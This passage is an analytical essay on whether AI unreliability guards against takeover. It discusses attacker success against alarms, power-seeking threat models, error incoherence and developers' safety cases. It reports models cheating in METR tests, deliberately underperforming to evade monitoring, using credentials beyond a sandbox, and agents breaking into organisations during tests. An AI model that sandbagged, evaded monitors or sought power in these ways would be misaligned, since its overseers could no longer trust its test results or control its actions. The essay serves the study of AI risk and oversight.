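The calculation assumes that nobody reacts to the failures. Suppose instead that each failed attempt raises an alarm with probability d, and that an alarm ends the whole operation. An attempt can then succeed, with probability p, or fail and raise the alarm, with probability (1 − p)d. Otherwise the attacker simply tries again. With no limit on the number of attempts, the chance that success comes before an alarm is

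p / (p + (1 − p)d)

With a limit of five attempts, the chance is slightly lower. The table gives one case of each kind:

| Chance that a failure raises the alarm | 30% success per attempt, at most five attempts | 1% success per attempt, no limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83% | 100% |
| 10% | 73% | 9% |
| 50% | 46% | 2% |
| 100% | 30% | 1% |

An unreliable attacker does badly once failures have consequences. Even a 10% chance of an alarm cuts the weaker attacker's success rate from 100% to 9%, but lowers the stronger one's by only ten points. The protection from alarms depends on attackers making errors, so it gradually weakens as models improve.

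A single attack may include some steps where mistakes go unnoticed and others where they could expose the attacker. An attacker looking for a flaw in a program can test thousands of ideas on a private copy without anyone noticing. Using the flaw against a live network is riskier, because failed logins and crashed services attract attention. Moving through the network unseen for weeks is riskier still, because one mistake may give the attacker away.

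Defenders can use repeated attempts too. In Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), an engineer at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, says that each round of searching with a new Claude model has left fewer and subtler bugs to find. But defenders have to find nearly all of the bugs, because an attacker may need only one.

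Repeated attempts also help only if their results can differ. If a model always solves 30% of problems and never solves the other 70%, its chance of solving a randomly chosen problem is still 30% after five attempts.

### Long plans in an unpredictable world

Barak and Edelman (2022) make a better argument against an AI takeover than one based on poor arithmetic, and it doesn't depend on AI making mistakes. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, they assume that AI systems will come to outperform people in many fields, including software engineering and hacking, but they still expect superior intelligence to help less and less as plans get longer.

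Strategy has been compared to weather forecasting. For the next few days, a complicated simulation is much more accurate than a simple rule. Over longer periods, small uncertainties grow until the simulation is no better than the rule. If business and politics work the same way, even a brilliant strategist can't see far enough ahead to outwit everyone else with a ten-year plan.

As evidence, Barak and Edelman cite Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests. Men who later became doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, heads of companies with at least 250 employees 0.85, and mayors 0.6. If leadership mainly rewarded the ability to process information, they argue, leaders would come from the top 0.1%.

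Barak and Edelman think the contest that matters is between an AI system with long-term goals and people who have help from AI systems with short-term goals. People can judge a bridge design or a program on its own merits, so they can leave such work to AI and handle the strategy themselves. For a takeover to happen, therefore, a powerful AI with long-term goals would have to exist, and AI systems without such goals would have to be much less useful in several important fields. Barak and Edelman doubt the second condition.

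If an agent gets a reward only after H steps, and each step has a probability q of leading to a dead end, it gets a useful signal in only (1 − q)ᴴ of its attempts. For 100 steps with a 5% risk at each, that is 0.6%. Barak and Edelman therefore expected developers to train powerful systems on short-term objectives. They argued that a system rewarded separately for each task has no reason to sacrifice one task for the sake of others.

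Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack did nearly that when they risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that could help only other agents. This counts against the prediction, although the agents cooperated for only a few days, and by "long-term" Barak and Edelman mean years.

The Swedish figures are weak support. Medical schools select students by grades and voters don't select mayors that way, so the scores may reflect selection more than what each job needs. We also can't learn much from differences among people about a system that can run as thousands of copies. The weather comparison is stronger, but an agent that can't predict the next ten years can still gather money and access that would be useful in most possible futures.

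The repeated-attempts argument applies poorly to takeovers, because a failed attempt to seize power would cause extreme alarm, and people would probably shut down similar systems as well as the one that tried. A reader made this argument in a comment under the essay, saying that an AI system would have to find only one strategy that beats people.

### What seeking power requires

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, gives a careful account of what such an attempt would take. It focuses on systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, engineering or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans based on a model of the world, and that model is accurate enough to represent what they would gain from having power over people.

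Carlsmith thus agrees with the critics that this kind of catastrophe requires planning. But his definition does not require exact recall or mental arithmetic, so a system that does its arithmetic in code could meet it. The system also does not have to be better than people at everything. Power is useful for almost any goal, so an agent whose goals differ from its developers' may have a reason to seek money or computing power, or to stop people from switching it off.

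Carlsmith broke the danger into six conditions, the first being that building such systems is feasible and the last that people's loss of power would be a catastrophe. He gave them probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, each assuming that the earlier conditions hold. Multiplied together, they come to about 5% by 2070, which he later raised to more than 10%. Because the estimate runs to 2070, someone could accept all of his reasoning and still think a takeover very unlikely in the next few years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that current systems lack the capabilities for a loss of control, although they are improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously.

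### From model to product

Unreliability may also protect people indirectly by slowing adoption. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on a paper with Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan separates the invention of a method from the products that use it and from their spread through society. He sees a big gap between models and products, and warns that tests of a model don't show whether a product will be useful.

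Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations usually give a system important work only after it has done less important work reliably. A system that pursued its instructions with no sense of context would fail at small jobs first, so nobody would put it in charge of large ones. On this view, the errors that customers see today also prevent AI from being used in places like power stations.

This sensibly describes how a hospital buys equipment, but it doesn't cover criminals, who can use an unreliable tool without anyone's approval. Buyers' caution also offers little protection during development. The agents that broke into Hugging Face and the three other organisations did so in the developers' own tests, before any customer had decided to trust them.

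A reply, *AI is not normal technology*, accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first but says it does not follow that the technology is normal. That logic seems right, since a much faster stage could follow a slow start, particularly if AI systems help to develop their successors.

### Incoherent errors

Another reason to expect accidents rather than takeovers comes from the way models fail. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether a model that goes wrong keeps going wrong in the same direction, as it would if it were pursuing the wrong goal. They split its error into two parts:

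error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much its results differ from one attempt to the next. The researchers call variance divided by total error the model's "error-incoherence". It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

If a model passes a single pass-or-fail test with probability p, its bias² is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p). These add up to 1 − p, the failure rate, so the incoherence, which is variance's share of that total, is p. A model that gets 99% of its sums right therefore has an incoherence of 99% if its errors are random, and zero if it always fails at the same sums.

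Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. For most experiments, they collected at least 30 answers to each question. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance.

Models usually reason longer on harder questions, so the team also split the answers to each question at the median length. The longer half was much more incoherent, although its average accuracy was about the same. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their errors were more consistent than those of smaller models on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

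The team also trained small transformers to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI will often look like industrial accidents, and less often like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The experiments support this for the models and tasks they covered. But incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise while total error falls. For example, if bias² falls from 0.10 to 0.01 and variance falls from 0.10 to 0.04 between one model and a later one, incoherence rises from 50% to 80%.

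An agent with a constant aim can also produce varied results. An agent trying to get past a barrier may try a stolen password on one run and a software flaw on the next. The experiments measured distance from a known correct answer, which doesn't distinguish such an agent from one with no aim. Hägele and colleagues expect bias to dominate if developers reward the wrong thing in training, and they think their tasks were largely free of that problem. GPT-5.6 Sol's frequent cheating in METR's tests looks like an example of that problem.

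Variance makes a long secret plan more likely to fail, because one erratic step can expose it, but it makes repeated attempts at a harmful task more likely to succeed, because the next attempt may avoid the last one's mistake. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several of o4-mini's answers divided the variance by the number of answers and left bias unchanged. With a bias² of 0.05 and a variance of 0.15, averaging ten answers would lower incoherence, the share of error due to variance, from 75% to 23%. They note that averaging is impractical for actions in the world, which an agent usually can't undo.

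### Inability as a safety argument

Developers use a version of the critics' argument when they decide whether to release a model. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four ways to argue that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Developers can argue that the system couldn't cause one (an inability argument), that safety measures would stop it (a control argument), or that it wouldn't cause one even though it could (a trustworthiness argument). For much more powerful systems, they might defer to the judgement of AI advisers that have proved credible.

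To argue that a model is unable to cause a certain harm, a developer identifies the tasks the harm would require and shows that the model fails at them, or at easier ones. The test has to include everything a real attacker would have, such as tools, notes and many attempts. Even a 70% failure rate on a network attack gives little assurance if the attacker can try five times unnoticed.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that developers would start with inability arguments and have to replace them once improving models crossed the danger thresholds. By late 2026, this had happened for cyberattacks but not for all other harms.

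In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* said the company could no longer rule out that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the highest danger level in OpenAI's safety framework. In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that it had. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

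OpenAI released Astra anyway, and now bases its safety case on control and trustworthiness. According to *Path to Astra*, OpenAI is at first limiting the most advanced cyber abilities to a group of testers. It also monitors every use of Astra that involves tools. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra was flagged for serious misaligned behaviour about half as often as its predecessor.

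Anthropic's safety argument for biology still depends, at least partly, on what the model cannot do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with new ones, because its weaknesses limit how far it can replace scarce experts. Anthropic nevertheless adds safeguards against biological misuse.

The company reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz quotes the results of an exercise in which teams used the model on two demanding scientific problems. Thirteen of the 16 participants on one problem, and 14 of the 16 on the other, said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without it. But no team's report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic attributes much of this to poor judgement, which a calculator and a notebook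 wouldn't fix. Examples include citing barely relevant papers and overrating the novelty of small changes.

Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but complains that Anthropic doesn't say what score would have changed it. He objects more strongly to the company's conclusion about AI research. Anthropic had described Opus 5.5 as far from replacing its researchers and found that AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development. METR (2026) tested that model on five tasks over ten working days but didn't check it against Anthropic's own thresholds. METR later estimated that AI was speeding up the work about 1.9 times, and Mowshowitz thinks that, given this estimate, no one can be confident that Mythos 5.2 falls short.

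Anthropic's argument about misalignment, the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions, relies less on inability. The August *Risk Report* (2026) first claims that Anthropic's models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly. Its remaining claims concern how likely the models are to have harmful aims and whether other measures would limit the damage. In an earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had already aimed to avoid relying on capability assessments, which it called difficult and subjective.

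In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still supported a "very low" risk rating by comparing the model with Claude Fable 5, which was at least as capable overall and had that rating. Anthropic raised the rating to "low" with the next models, citing the recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Mowshowitz reports that METR questioned the August report's methods but agreed that the risk was low.

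Critics of system cards doubt that the tests measure what they should. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that the card is in places more reassuring than its evidence justifies, partly because models may recognise that they are being tested. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 expressed this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. In more than 1,800 scenarios with a deliberately weak barrier, Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside it 3.1% of the time, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. That drop is encouraging, but some of it may be due to the model suspecting a test.

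Another problem with inability arguments is that they assume a model that fails a test couldn't have passed it. OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately underperform without detection when researchers pushed it to evade monitoring. OpenAI hasn't found that Astra does this unprompted, and Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. But a low score is weaker evidence of inability when the model is capable of scoring low on purpose.

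Even a sound inability argument covers only the model the developer tested. Anthropic has postponed the first stage of training for its next generation of models from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve its security and its alignment standards first, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay a precaution and said no incident had prompted it. The company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.
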